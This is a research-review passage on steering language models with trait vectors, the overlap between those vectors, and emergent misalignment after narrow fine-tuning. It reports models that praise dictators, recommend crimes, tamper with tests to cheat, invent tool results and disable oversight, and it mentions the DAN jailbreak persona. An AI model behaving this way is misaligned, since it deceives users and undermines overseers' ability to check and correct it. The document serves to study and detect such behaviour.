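| *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* | A 35-billion-parameter model | Five traits of an agent | Probes and a sparse autoencoder | Not compared here | At most 0.086 |

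The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because the models and some of the traits also differ. None of the four studies extracted the same traits from the same model with both methods and published both matrices with their values.

### Averages, opposites and subtraction

The average cosine between trait directions can depend heavily on whether signs are kept. The ten cosines from Bhandari and colleagues average 0.01 with their signs and 0.39 without them. The signed average is near zero only because four of the ten pairs involve neuroticism. Reversing that direction and calling it emotional stability would raise the signed average to 0.39 without changing anything in the model. An average similarity is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say how they treated signs. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) avoids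 this problem by reporting the mean and maximum absolute cosines over all 21 pairs of its seven trait directions, along with the signed range.

The average signed cosine doesn't measure how strongly traits overlap when the list includes both ends of every trait. If the list is the ten ends of the Big Five, and opposite ends are exact opposites, any two traits contribute two positive and two negative cosines of the same size, which cancel. Only the five pairs of opposites remain, each at -1, so the average over all 45 pairs is -0.11 however strongly the traits overlap. Ignoring the signs only partly solves this, because the five pairs of opposites would give an average of 0.11 even if the five traits were independent.

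Subtracting a mean can remove a misleading overlap or create a misleading opposition. In the earlier toy example, the average malicious answer, (3, 2, 3), and the average harmless one, (1, 1, 1), have a cosine of 0.98 because both contain whatever is common to all the model's answers. Raw averages would make malice and kindness look almost identical, so researchers need to subtract something before comparing them.

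But subtracting the average of the trait directions themselves overcorrects when the list is short. If five directions all had the same cosine with one another, whether 0.1 or 0.9, subtracting their average would leave every pair at exactly -0.25. The real matrix changes in much the same way. With neuroticism reversed, its ten cosines are all positive. After the subtraction, nine of the ten are negative, and their mean is -0.25. Only extraversion and openness still have a positive cosine, at 0.31. Conscientiousness and extraversion, which were unrelated at 0.04, now look like opposites at -0.60. With hundreds of traits this distortion nearly disappears, since 240 equally correlated directions would end up at -0.004. Principal component analysis normally begins with this subtraction.

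Overlap between directions also distorts measurements of how far a model has moved. In the toy model, the push of 3 units along malice also raised the flattery reading by 1.33. Counting that as a separate change would make the total movement 3.28 units instead of 3. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* corrects for this by whitening, which uses the table of cosines between the trait directions to undo their overlap. In the toy model, whitening changes the readings to 2.92 and 0.68, which brings the total back to 3. The study used whitening to test whether the overlap alone made its fine-tuned models appear to drift along one main direction. It also repeated the analysis on the full activations, where the choice of trait directions has no influence, and one direction still accounted for far more of the drift than random movement would.

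**The layer** matters as well. Trait directions in Qwen2.5-7B change sharply after the 20th layer. *PERSONA* took its vectors for the instruction-tuned version from that layer, so its cosines could be quite different a few layers away. Bhandari and colleagues use weighted sums across layers. If the weights for one trait favoured early layers and those for another favoured late ones, the summed directions could have a low cosine even if the traits overlapped at every layer.

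### Flattery, malice and invention

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, compared flattery with the six traits of HEXACO, a model of human personality that adds honesty-humility to traits much like the Big Five. They wrote 200 contrasting pairs for flattery and for each HEXACO trait, then took the difference in average activations between the two sides of the pairs at the middle layers of four small models, two from the Llama 3.2 family and two from Qwen 2.5. Flattery was closest to extraversion, correlated notably with honesty-humility, and had little or no correlation with openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. The paper plots its cosines without listing them, so they are hard to compare with those in the other studies.

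These results differ from what psychology would suggest. Jain and colleagues had proposed that flattery might be roughly agreeableness minus conscientiousness, but their preliminary results gave the main role to extraversion and almost none to conscientiousness. The link with honesty-humility is even more surprising, because people who score low on that trait flatter others to get what they want, so flattery should point away from it. Jain and colleagues suggest that modesty, one part of honesty-humility, may amplify flattery, which implies that the two point the same way. But one of their formulas for flattery subtracts modesty.

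Tone may explain the link with extraversion. Flattering answers and extraverted answers are both likely to be warm and enthusiastic, and subtracting averages would leave that shared tone in both vectors. Jain and colleagues say their examples need more varied language and styles to keep the traits from becoming entangled. They had not yet steered the models, so their result covers only the geometry of the vectors.

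No matrix with published values gives a cosine between any two of malice, flattery and hallucination. The usual extraction method would probably raise all three cosines, because the instructions that discourage these traits all describe a good assistant, one that is respectively kind, frank or willing to admit what it doesn't know. Each vector would then include some general movement away from good behaviour. The contrast between a hostile tone and an ingratiating one would lower the cosine between malice and flattery.

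To settle how strongly the traits correlate, researchers would need all three directions from the same layer of the same model, with at least two independently extracted versions of each. Suppose the cosine between the malice and flattery directions were 0.3. If two versions of the same trait's direction had a cosine of 0.95, the overlap between malice and flattery would be modest. If the two versions had a cosine of only 0.5, correcting for noise would put the true cosine between malice and flattery at about 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

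## Does steering one trait move the others?

Steering along one trait direction changes the activation's projection onto any other trait direction by the length of the steering vector times the cosine between the two directions. With a steering vector of length 8, the projection changes by 1.6 if the cosine is 0.2 and by 6 if it is 0.75, which is near the top of the published range of cosines.

The model's answers may not match these readings. In experiments, they have sometimes shown the second trait more strongly than the cosine suggests, and sometimes barely at all.

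### Nervous and careless

*PERSONA* tested two of its overlapping vectors, nervous and careless, which had a cosine similarity of 0.601 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers added only the nervous vector, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 on each trait.

| Multiple of the nervous vector | Nervous score | Careless score |
|---|---|---|
| -1 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
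| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |

At the highest strength, the nervous score rose by 83.8 points and the careless score by 15.4, or 18 percent as much. At half that strength, the careless score rose 24 percent as much as the nervous score. The paper concludes that steering stays well targeted even when the vectors aren't orthogonal.

The side effect is smaller than the overlap would suggest. If the two vectors were about equally long, adding the nervous vector twice would move the reading on careless as far as adding the careless vector 1.2 times. But adding the careless vector once raised the careless score to 83.8, while adding the nervous vector twice raised it only to 18.2. The nervous vector may have been much shorter, but the paper doesn't give the lengths. Or the later layers may respond mainly to the part of the careless vector that the nervous vector doesn't share, which makes up 64 percent of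 the careless vector's squared length.

The careless vector's effect also depended unusually strongly on the layer where the researchers added it. At the same multiple, it raised the careless score to 84.4 at layer 20 but only to 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25. A trait this sensitive to layer may not respond to a vector that only partly matches its own.

The researchers then added the inventive vector, which overlaps little with the other two. It raised the inventive score from 63.3 to 88.4, while the nervous score went from 13.0 to 12.8 and the careless score from 2.8 to 3.5. When they added the inventive and nervous vectors together, the careless score was 11.2, exactly the baseline plus the two separate side effects. So the side effects in this model were modest and predictable, at least for these three vectors at a strength of 1.

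Another test held the outgoing vector fixed and varied the compassionate one. Extraversion moved by at most 1.2 points at any of five neighbouring layers, and the paper presents this as proof that the traits are causally independent. The test was weak because the model already scored 91 for agreeableness without the compassionate vector. Doubling that vector raised agreeableness by only 7.4 points, so a side effect on extraversion was unlikely to show up.

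Steering also changed how often the model complied with harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. The rate was 25.3 percent without steering, 29.1 percent with the careless vector, and 21.1 percent with the nervous vector. If the shared part of the two vectors controlled compliance, both should have moved it in the same direction. The changes are only about four points each, and the paper reports no margin of error, but they are more evidence that two trait vectors with a high cosine similarity can have different effects.

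### Five directions, one change in behaviour

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* found the reverse. Five trait directions changed behaviour in much the same way, though the cosines between them were at most 0.086. In the experiment, a version of Qwen 3.5 with 35 billion parameters worked on 50 tasks with tools for running code, searching the web, reading and writing files, and asking the user for help. Without steering, 78 percent of its tool calls were requests for help.

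The study measured autonomy by whether the model got through a task without asking the user anything, and deference by the reverse. It measured tool use by the number of calls other than requests for help, persistence by the number of turns, and risk by the share of calls that ran code or wrote a file. The table gives effect sizes, the difference between the steered and unsteered averages divided by the standard deviation. By a common convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

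| Vector added | Autonomy | Tool use | Persistence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | -0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk calibration | 1.29 | 0.26 | -0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

Every vector, including the one for deference, made the model less likely to ask for help. The deference vector may have had this effect because its contrasting prompts were about following instructions literally and not challenging them, and a model that does what it was told has less reason to ask. The persistence vector made the model take fewer turns, the opposite of what its label suggests. The paper concludes that steering the five traits mostly moves the model along one "agency axis", which runs from deferring to the user to acting alone.

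This is compatible with nearly orthogonal vectors. A cosine compares two directions, but behaviour depends on how the later layers respond to each of them. Suppose the activation's position along a single direction determines whether the model asks or acts. Five vectors at right angles can each have a cosine of 0.45 with that direction (one divided by the square root of five). Steering by 8 along any one of them would move the activation about 3.6 along that direction and leave its projections on the other four vectors unchanged. The nervous and careless vectors may be the opposite case, overlapping heavily in a component that the later layers mostly ignore.

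The five vectors also came from different layers, the 15th for deference and the 21st to 23rd for the rest, and cosines between layers are hard to interpret, according to the paper. Only the tool-use and risk-calibration vectors came from the same layer, and their cosine was -0.065. The tool-use vector made the model call more tools, but the risk vector made it ask less and did not reliably replace asking with any other behavior.

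The vectors that got the model to act led to different actions. With each vector at its most effective setting, 48 percent of calls ran code under the autonomy vector, up from none, and 88 percent were web searches under the tool-use vector. Under the deference vector, 63 percent were searches and the rest were a mixture. A monitor that counted only requests for help would have missed these differences.

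### False side effects

The single agency axis is partly a result of how the study scored behavior. A model that has stopped producing usable output never asks for help, so it gets a perfect score for autonomy. This happened at a strength of 5, when the autonomy vector left the model making no tool calls in any of the 50 tasks.

The same problem probably explains the two largest numbers in the table. All five effect sizes on the autonomy measure are consistent with the unsteered model having asked for nothing in 27 of the 50 tasks. With that baseline, the effect size would be 1.29 if steering eliminated requests from every task. The persistence and risk vectors both reached exactly that value, and neither reliably increased the other tool calls. The paper classes both as failures that only suppressed behaviour. The other three vectors made the model act more, which is still good evidence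 for a shared effect but not for the five traits being a single trait.

The autonomy and deference measures also come from the same count, so any vector that moves one must move the other by the same amount. The paper says tool use and risk provide an independent check. They count different calls, but each task allowed at most five turns, so each turn the model uses to ask leaves one fewer for acting.

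When an LLM judge scores the traits, an apparent side effect can be a scoring error. Nervous text tends to be hesitant and jump between worries, and a judge might mistake that for carelessness even when the advice is thorough. In the test of the nervous vector, a 15-point error of this kind would account for the whole side effect.

*PERSONA* checked its judge, GPT-4.1-mini, more carefully than most studies, but not for confusing one trait with another. Three human experts rated 200 answers, and their average ratings correlated with the judge's scores at 0.91. Judges from Anthropic and Google gave nearly the same scores when they rated the main steering results. Both checks seem to have compared ratings of the trait being steered. To test for confusion between traits, people would need to score nervous answers for carelessness, ideally including some written by a nervous but careful person.

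Steering tests can also miss side effects. Calm and dependable overlap heavily, but the unsteered model already scored near the top of the scale on both, so adding the calm vector could hardly raise either score. Subtracting the vector is a better test because it lowered calm from 96 to 55, and dependability could have fallen too. The paper doesn't report what happened to dependability.

Steering with random vectors of the same length, as a control, would help with most of these problems. If a random vector also made the model stop asking for help, or raised its carelessness score, the effect came from disruption rather than the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran such controls for the trait they were steering, but neither of these two cross-trait experiments included them.

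### Traits the model already shows

Whether steering one trait moves another depends partly on where the model starts. Zeng and colleagues sorted their 53 traits into three groups. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 and steering added no more than 10 points, averaged over the layers they tried. They called it steerable if the model started below 70 and steering added at least 10. The remaining traits, which they called intractable, started low and barely moved, or gave no usable vector.

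| Group of traits | Number | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist's manner | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General style and character | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Primary school teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Working as an agent | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The general row for gpt-oss-20b leaves out malice, because the model refused to produce the malicious examples.

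All nine agent traits, such as resourcefulness and attention to the goal, were natural in both models, as were the traits that make a teacher patient or gentle. The steerable traits were mostly things that developers train a chat model not to do, or don't ask it to do. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked ten of the therapist traits as undesirable, including over-validating and crossing personal boundaries, and none of the ten was natural in either model.

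The largest average gains in Qwen3-8B were for hyperbole (42 points), impoliteness (41), sticking rigidly to a protocol (39) and hallucination (39). In gpt-oss-20b they were for hyperbole (46), playfulness (40), excessive validation (35) and sycophancy (33). Sycophancy and hallucination, two of the three traits researchers have studied most, were among the easiest to amplify, though each ranked in the top five in only one of the models.

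Steering also moved some of the gpt-oss model's traits in the wrong direction. Its humour score fell by 27 points on average when it was steered towards humour, which suggests that the steering damaged jokes the model would have made without it.

The "natural" label partly reflects the scale. A trait that starts at 92 can't gain more than 8 points, so it can never count as steerable, however good its vector. Subtracting the vector can still lower the trait. In *PERSONA*, this reduced dependability from 94 to 69 and compassion from 91 to 72. Zeng and colleagues did not systematically test subtraction, so their map shows only which traits can be added to a model.

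The labels are fairly robust to the choice of cut-offs. Moving the baseline threshold to 65 or 75 changed no labels, and moving the gain threshold to 5 or 15 changed at most ten per model.

### Steering two traits at once

Zeng and colleagues then steered Qwen3-8B with each of the 171 pairs of the 19 general traits, adding both vectors at layer 20 and at the highest strength they used. They compared each trait's score with its score when steered alone. A pair was constructive if both traits kept a score of at least 50 and lost no more than 20 points, dominant if one trait stayed at 50 or above while the other lost more than 20, and destructive if both lost more than 20.

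| Pair | Number | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Average cosine of the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both natural | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 | |
| Both steerable | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 | |
| All pairs, by outcome | 171 | 64 | 67 | 40 | 0.13 / -0.02 / 0.24 |

In 107 of the 171 pairs (63 percent), at least one trait lost more than 20 points when the other was added. All 40 collapses were in pairs of steerable traits, including malice with flattery, malice with anger, and malice with sarcasm. When a pair included a natural trait, that trait held up, and at worst the steerable one weakened.

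That protection rests on only three natural traits, each of which appears in 16 of the 48 mixed pairs. One of the three seems to be loquaciousness, which could survive steering that ruined everything else about an answer, because a judge would probably still call a rambling answer long-winded.

The pairs that collapse had the highest average cosine, which is hard to explain with simple geometry. One would expect collapse in pairs whose vectors oppose each other. Anger and malice are similar traits, so steering towards one should help the other.

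Overshooting could explain it. Each vector was already at the maximum strength, and two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.24 add up to one 1.57 times as long as either alone. If the combined vector damages the text or triggers a refusal, the judge will score both traits lower. But overshooting can't fully explain the result, because the difference in length is small on average: two vectors with a cosine of -0.02 still add up to 1.40 times the length. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test random vectors of the same length, the control that would distinguish a clash between traits from overshooting.

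Strength may also explain why combined traits seemed to interfere with each other much less in *PERSONA*, which tested a few pairs at moderate strength, while Zeng and colleagues tested all the pairs at full strength. When the inventive and nervous vectors were added together at a strength of 1, the two traits scored 87.9 and 44.8, against 88.4 and 45.6 when steered alone. In a test with questions based on a personality questionnaire, adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both traits, and subtracting compassionate from outgoing kept extraversion high while lowering agreeableness.

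### What the composition theorems assume

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, try to prove when two traits will combine. Their theorems cover the case where the first trait's vector is added to the activation once, followed by some multiple of the second trait's vector.

If the cosine between the two trait vectors is zero or positive, adding a large enough multiple of the second vector to the first brings out both traits. The multiple required is roughly 1 minus the cosine. At a cosine of 0.5, for example, the first vector already provides half of the steering required for the second trait, so adding half of the second vector is enough. If the cosine is negative, no multiple works, because strengthening one trait weakens the other.

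A companion theorem covers removing the second trait while keeping the first. If the two vectors are orthogonal, subtracting enough of the second suppresses its trait and leaves the first trait intact. If they are opposed, subtracting a multiple within a certain range does the same. If they are mildly aligned, the theorem guarantees only that the second trait will not reach full strength with only a small amount of the second vector. It doesn't guarantee that subtraction can remove the trait, since subtracting the second vector would also take away some of the first.

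These results depend on strong assumptions. For small pushes along a trait's direction, the trait's score must rise in proportion to the push, with an error that grows with the square of the push. Training a model towards a trait must mainly amplify what already lies along that trait's direction. Adding either vector alone must bring its trait close to the maximum.

The last condition fails for some traits. In *PERSONA*, doubling the self-interested vector raised its score only from 8 to 21 out of 100, and doubling the solitary vector brought its score to 62. The small-push condition probably fails for the 171 pairs, since the vectors were added at full strength. The theorem's prediction is still partly right for these pairs. Pairs in which one trait displaced the other had a lower average cosine than pairs that combined well. But the pairs with the highest average cosine, which should combine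 most easily under the theorem, collapsed.

The impossibility result for opposed traits also depends on fixing the first vector at a multiple of 1. Suppose the vectors have length 1 and a cosine of -0.5. Adding each of them twice gives a reading of 2 - 1 = 1 on both directions, the same reading each vector gives on its own direction when added alone. So the arithmetic allows both traits if both vectors are added more strongly, and the limit is how much steering can be applied before the model's text becomes incoherent.

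Ma and colleagues did not test any of this by steering. In their experiments, they tested a method for measuring traits and found that its scores changed less than questionnaire scores when they reworded the prompts. Another of their theorems, about building new characters from the Big Five, assumes that the five directions are exactly orthogonal, but they acknowledge that trait directions can correlate and that moving one may partly move others.

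### The cost of forcing directions apart

If overlap between trait directions causes side effects, a researcher can remove the overlap before steering. For openness, this means subtracting whatever lies along the other four Big Five directions and steering with the remainder. By construction, steering then doesn't change the readings along those four directions.

Judging by the matrix that Bhandari and colleagues published, openness would keep 65 percent of its length after this subtraction, extraversion 66 percent, neuroticism 72 percent, agreeableness 81 percent and conscientiousness 83 percent. A push of a given size along the cleaned openness direction would therefore raise the original openness reading only 65 percent as much. Getting the full effect back would take a push about 1.5 times as large, and larger pushes make the text worse.

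That is only the geometric loss. The loss in behavioural effect could be larger or smaller, depending on whether the part that openness shares with the other traits is what makes text seem open-minded. Bhandari and colleagues found that steering was much weaker with fully orthogonal directions, which suggests that the shared part produces much of the effect. Their compromise of separating only the most overlapping pairs loses less. Removing just extraversion from openness leaves 73 percent of its length.

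They also projected all five directions onto a smaller set of principal components, keeping over 95 percent of the variation among them. This removes noise but doesn't separate the traits. They describe the result as evidence that personality occupies a shared low-dimensional subspace. But any five vectors span at most five of the model's thousands of dimensions, so the result is weak evidence that the traits have a common source.

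Results from the 35-billion-parameter model suggest that this remedy has a limit. The model's vectors were already almost orthogonal, but steering with three of them still pushed it towards acting alone. Orthogonalising separates the readings at one layer, but later layers can still mix the effects.

### Describing a trait and acting on it

Side effects can also depend on whether researchers ask a model to describe itself, ask what it would do, or give it a task. These methods give different results even without steering. Ma and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B with two personality questionnaires and with an LLM judge that scored its answers to open questions, all on a scale up to 100.

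| Trait | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Judge's score of open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 62.5 | 77.7 | 97.7 |
| Extraversion | 57.5 | 74.0 | 39.3 |
| Neuroticism | 42.5 | 30.6 | 12.1 |

The model comes across as moderately conscientious and fairly outgoing in its questionnaire answers, but as extremely conscientious and rather reserved in its open-ended answers. Its extraversion score on the shorter questionnaire also varied with a standard deviation of about 10 points when the researchers reworded the questions.

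Steering can shift a model's self-descriptions while hardly changing its open-ended answers, as Frising and Balcells found. A study that looked only at self-descriptions could therefore report a strong effect, and perhaps strong side effects, that a user would never notice. *PERSONA* avoided this problem by turning each of 44 questionnaire items into a situation. Instead of asking the model whether it is careless, a question might describe an important job interview the next morning and ask how the model would prepare.

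An answer to such a question only describes behaviour. Zeng and colleagues tested autonomy that way, with questions such as how an agent should proceed when a user wants a follow-up to yesterday's call. Both of their models scored so high that autonomy counted as a default. The Qwen 3.5 model in the tool experiment, which could act, used 78 percent of its tool calls to ask the user for help. The models and tasks differ, so the gap may not come from the form of the test. But if a single model acts differently from how it describes its behaviour, a vector extracted from written answers could have side effects on tool use that no written test would reveal. None of these studies steered a trait and then compared the model's account of itself with what it did when it had tools.

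## Is there one direction for bad character, or does malice have parts?

In the experiments described so far, researchers picked a trait and then looked for its direction. Researchers have also found malice by accident. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Betley was fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code for an unrelated experiment when he happened to ask it about its alignment, and its reply described it as misaligned.

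Betley and colleagues (2025) followed this up by fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad example.

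The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 percent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6 percent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Beckmann and Butlin put the rate at 50 percent of evaluation questions, but they may be counting questions that drew at least one misaligned answer.

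*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls from the same experiment. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. The second control is more informative because the code was nearly identical but the user had a good reason to ask for it. The code alone therefore can't explain the misalignment, and the implied intent of whoever supplies the code seems to matter.

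In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects other than programming, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Training on wrong answers in any one of these subjects produced more broad misalignment than training on insecure code did. When they asked the model trained on wrong car-maintenance answers for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

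They also tested two simpler explanations for the misalignment. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, which suggests that the extra training wasn't just wearing away safety training. They then tested whether the misalignment came from traces of a malicious writer in the wrong answers, which a language model had written on instruction. Misalignment still appeared when they instead rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers it produced itself, even though a reward is a single number and conveys much less than a written example. The reasoning these models wrote before answering sometimes mentioned another character, such as a "bad boy persona" or DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a role that users give a chatbot to get it to ignore its rules.

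### The toxic persona feature

To find out what fine-tuning on bad data had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on its middle layer. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity increased most after the fine-tuning and steered the model with each. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding any of them made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better.

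The strongest was one they named the toxic persona. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it is active on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a part. Steering with it produces answers in the style of a comically evil character. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Its activity also rose when only 5 percent of the training answers were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

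Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result without an autoencoder. In Wang and colleagues' account, they took the usual difference of averages between one fine-tuned model's misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to a normal model made it misaligned, and removing it from many other misaligned models made them less so. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, report that directions extracted from models with different training data had cosines mostly above 0.8 in the original tests. Cosines between directions for different traits were at most about 0.75, so the directions from different training data look like several measurements of the same thing.

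Nadaf offers the strongest causal evidence, although it comes from one author and one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He extracted the direction before the model had any bad training. The model read the same answer twice, once after a prompt that called the speaker dangerously reckless and once after one that called the speaker careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations could reflect only what the model had been told about the speaker. Nadaf did this in four subjects (code, medicine, finance and sport) and kept the four main directions in each. The four subjects' sets of directions overlapped about 650 times as much as random sets would.

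He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations at every step. None of its answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7 percent without the removal and 27.5 percent when he removed the same number of random directions. Adding the persona directions to the original model, with no bad training, made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned, while adding a random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers.

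This result has two qualifications. Removing the directions during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on, so it may have blocked the ability to portray any bad adviser, leaving the model with no narrow lesson to generalize from. Removing the directions after training, while the model wrote, eliminated only 36 percent of the misalignment, either because the finished model has other ways of producing bad behaviour or because removal at that stage is a weaker intervention.

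The shared structure also has more than one direction. Nadaf used four directions per subject and combined them into a common core of eight. This core overlaps with the direction towards the Assistant that Lu and colleagues identified, with an average cosine of 0.565. Removing only the part of the persona directions outside this overlap still reduced misalignment to zero, so in this model malice is more than a departure from the Assistant.

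### Persona directions as gateways

Beckmann and Butlin argue that 6,000 coding examples could not teach a model what to say about dictators. One of their examples is a model that Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) trained to answer a coding question with a command that deletes all of a folder's files. When asked whom it would invite to dinner, the model named Hitler. File-deletion examples don't contain the material for that reply, so the material must already have been in the weights. Beckmann and Butlin hypothesise that a persona direction is a gateway, meaning that the model's position along it determines which of its existing repertoires of behaviour are in use. Fine-tuning moves the model along the direction, which makes a whole repertoire available at once.

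A change in the weights can act like steering. Developers often fine-tune a model by training a small add-on called a LoRA adapter and leaving the original weights unchanged. An adapter can learn to add the same vector to every activation. If that vector points along the malice direction, fine-tuning and steering are the same operation. Beckmann and Butlin also cite evidence that training reduces error faster by shifting the persona than by learning the narrow habit alone.

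The gateway account fits how quickly the effect reverses. Wang and colleagues gave the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code 35 more training steps on good data. Secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1 percent, and correct health advice, which is unrelated to the original fault, reduced it to 0.5 percent. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The broad disposition nearly disappeared while some of the narrow habit remained, which is hard to explain if the two were the same thing.

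Beckmann and Butlin see further support in the finding that steering has its largest effect in a narrow band of central layers and almost none in late ones. On their account, a gateway must be set before the later layers select what to compute, so steering after that selection changes little. The pattern is consistent with this account, but many others would probably also predict that a feature summarising a whole passage steers best in the middle layers, because the early layers have not yet computed it and the late layers are already determining the next word.

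The hypothesis also makes a stronger, more testable claim that a persona direction shapes behaviour across most or all contexts. Li and colleagues found a narrower effect when they tested 822 questions from real chatbot users that a malicious model could plausibly answer harmfully. Before any bad training, they measured how far each question's activation lay from the average activation of the bad training questions. After the training, the closer questions drew more malicious answers. Across twelve combinations of model and training data, the rank correlation between distance and malice averaged -0.73, where -1 would mean that distance perfectly predicted the order. Before the bad training, the correlation was close to zero.

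So the gateway, if there is one, has a stronger effect on questions that resemble the training data. That doesn't refute the hypothesis, because an adapter may have a larger effect on familiar inputs. A model could therefore give malicious answers about investments but harmless ones about gardening.

Li and colleagues go further and conclude that emergent misalignment is not an evil persona. They compared badly trained models with models instructed to be evil. Across four models, the average correlation with distance was -0.75 after bad training and only -0.08 under the instruction. But the correlation under the instruction varied widely between models. It was 0.69 in Gemma-3-27B and -0.66 in Olmo-3.1-32B. Bad training gave -0.65 in Olmo, so the two kinds of malice were indistinguishable on this measure in that model. The scores also came from an LLM judge whose ratings correlated with a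 human's at only 0.60.

### Models that don't share the direction

The high cosines between differently trained models came from similar training sets. In the medical, financial and extreme-sports sets, a person asks for advice and an assistant gives bad advice. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with other kinds of data, including a set in which the assistant professes unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the sets as code without changing their content.

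| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine between the directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | -0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
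| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | -0.12 |

The format of the training data mattered more than its content. Training on bad medical advice gave a direction closer to the one from unpopular tastes than to the one from the same medical advice written as code. The advice and taste models could share a general oddness of character, or something about how a chat model answers when it stops behaving like the Assistant. They can't share an interest in causing harm learned from the examples, because the taste examples were harmless.

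Noise probably accounts for some of the low cosines. Converting a training set to the other format cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average, and fewer misaligned answers give a less precise direction. But when Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model that had learned bad medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5 to 15.3 percent, which noise can't easily explain. Removing the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.3 percent. They compared these figures only with the unmodified model, so disruption from the removal itself could have caused some of the rise, but removing a direction common to all misaligned models should have lowered the rate.

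Nadaf's evidence for a shared structure has the same limit. The three models whose activations shifted in nearly the same direction were fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. Nadaf also fine-tuned the model on insecure code but left that version out of this comparison. His persona directions for code came from the model before fine-tuning, using similar descriptions of a reckless or careful speaker for every subject. His results and those of Li and colleagues are compatible if a model has a common representation of bad speakers but training on code affects it only weakly or through a different mechanism.

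### The parts of malice

Wang and colleagues' ten features are the best evidence against a single direction. Besides the toxic persona, they include features for sarcastic advice, satire, sarcasm in fiction, descriptions of what not to do, understatement and scathing reviews. The ten directions have higher cosine similarities with one another than the directions of random features do, but they are far from identical.

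The features also have different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while steering with the satire feature did make it less accurate. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate the satire features, and training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate the understatement feature. Models trained on obviously wrong data gave more absurd answers, while those trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy. No model's pattern of bad behaviour matched that of any one feature. Wang and colleagues treat the link between satire features and absurd answers as suggestive, because they tested only one fine-tuned model per dataset.

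A second experiment separated malice from dishonesty. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests that check the code. These models scored zero on the main misalignment test, but they more often claimed results from tools they didn't have and disabled oversight when it got in the way of a goal. A deception feature was among those that most increased the false tool claims, and a feature for descriptions of crimes most increased the sabotage of oversight. The toxic persona increased the sabotage but not the false tool claims.

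The same feature did increase invented answers to questions about events after the model's training data ended. This is compatible with its lack of effect on accuracy, because a model can get ordinary facts right and still make up an answer when it has no facts. Whether malice comes with invention therefore depends on which kind of invention researchers test.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar mixture in four open models. Bad training amplified features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and suppressed features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Although training changed many features, steering with one at a time was enough to produce misalignment rates of up to 62 percent.

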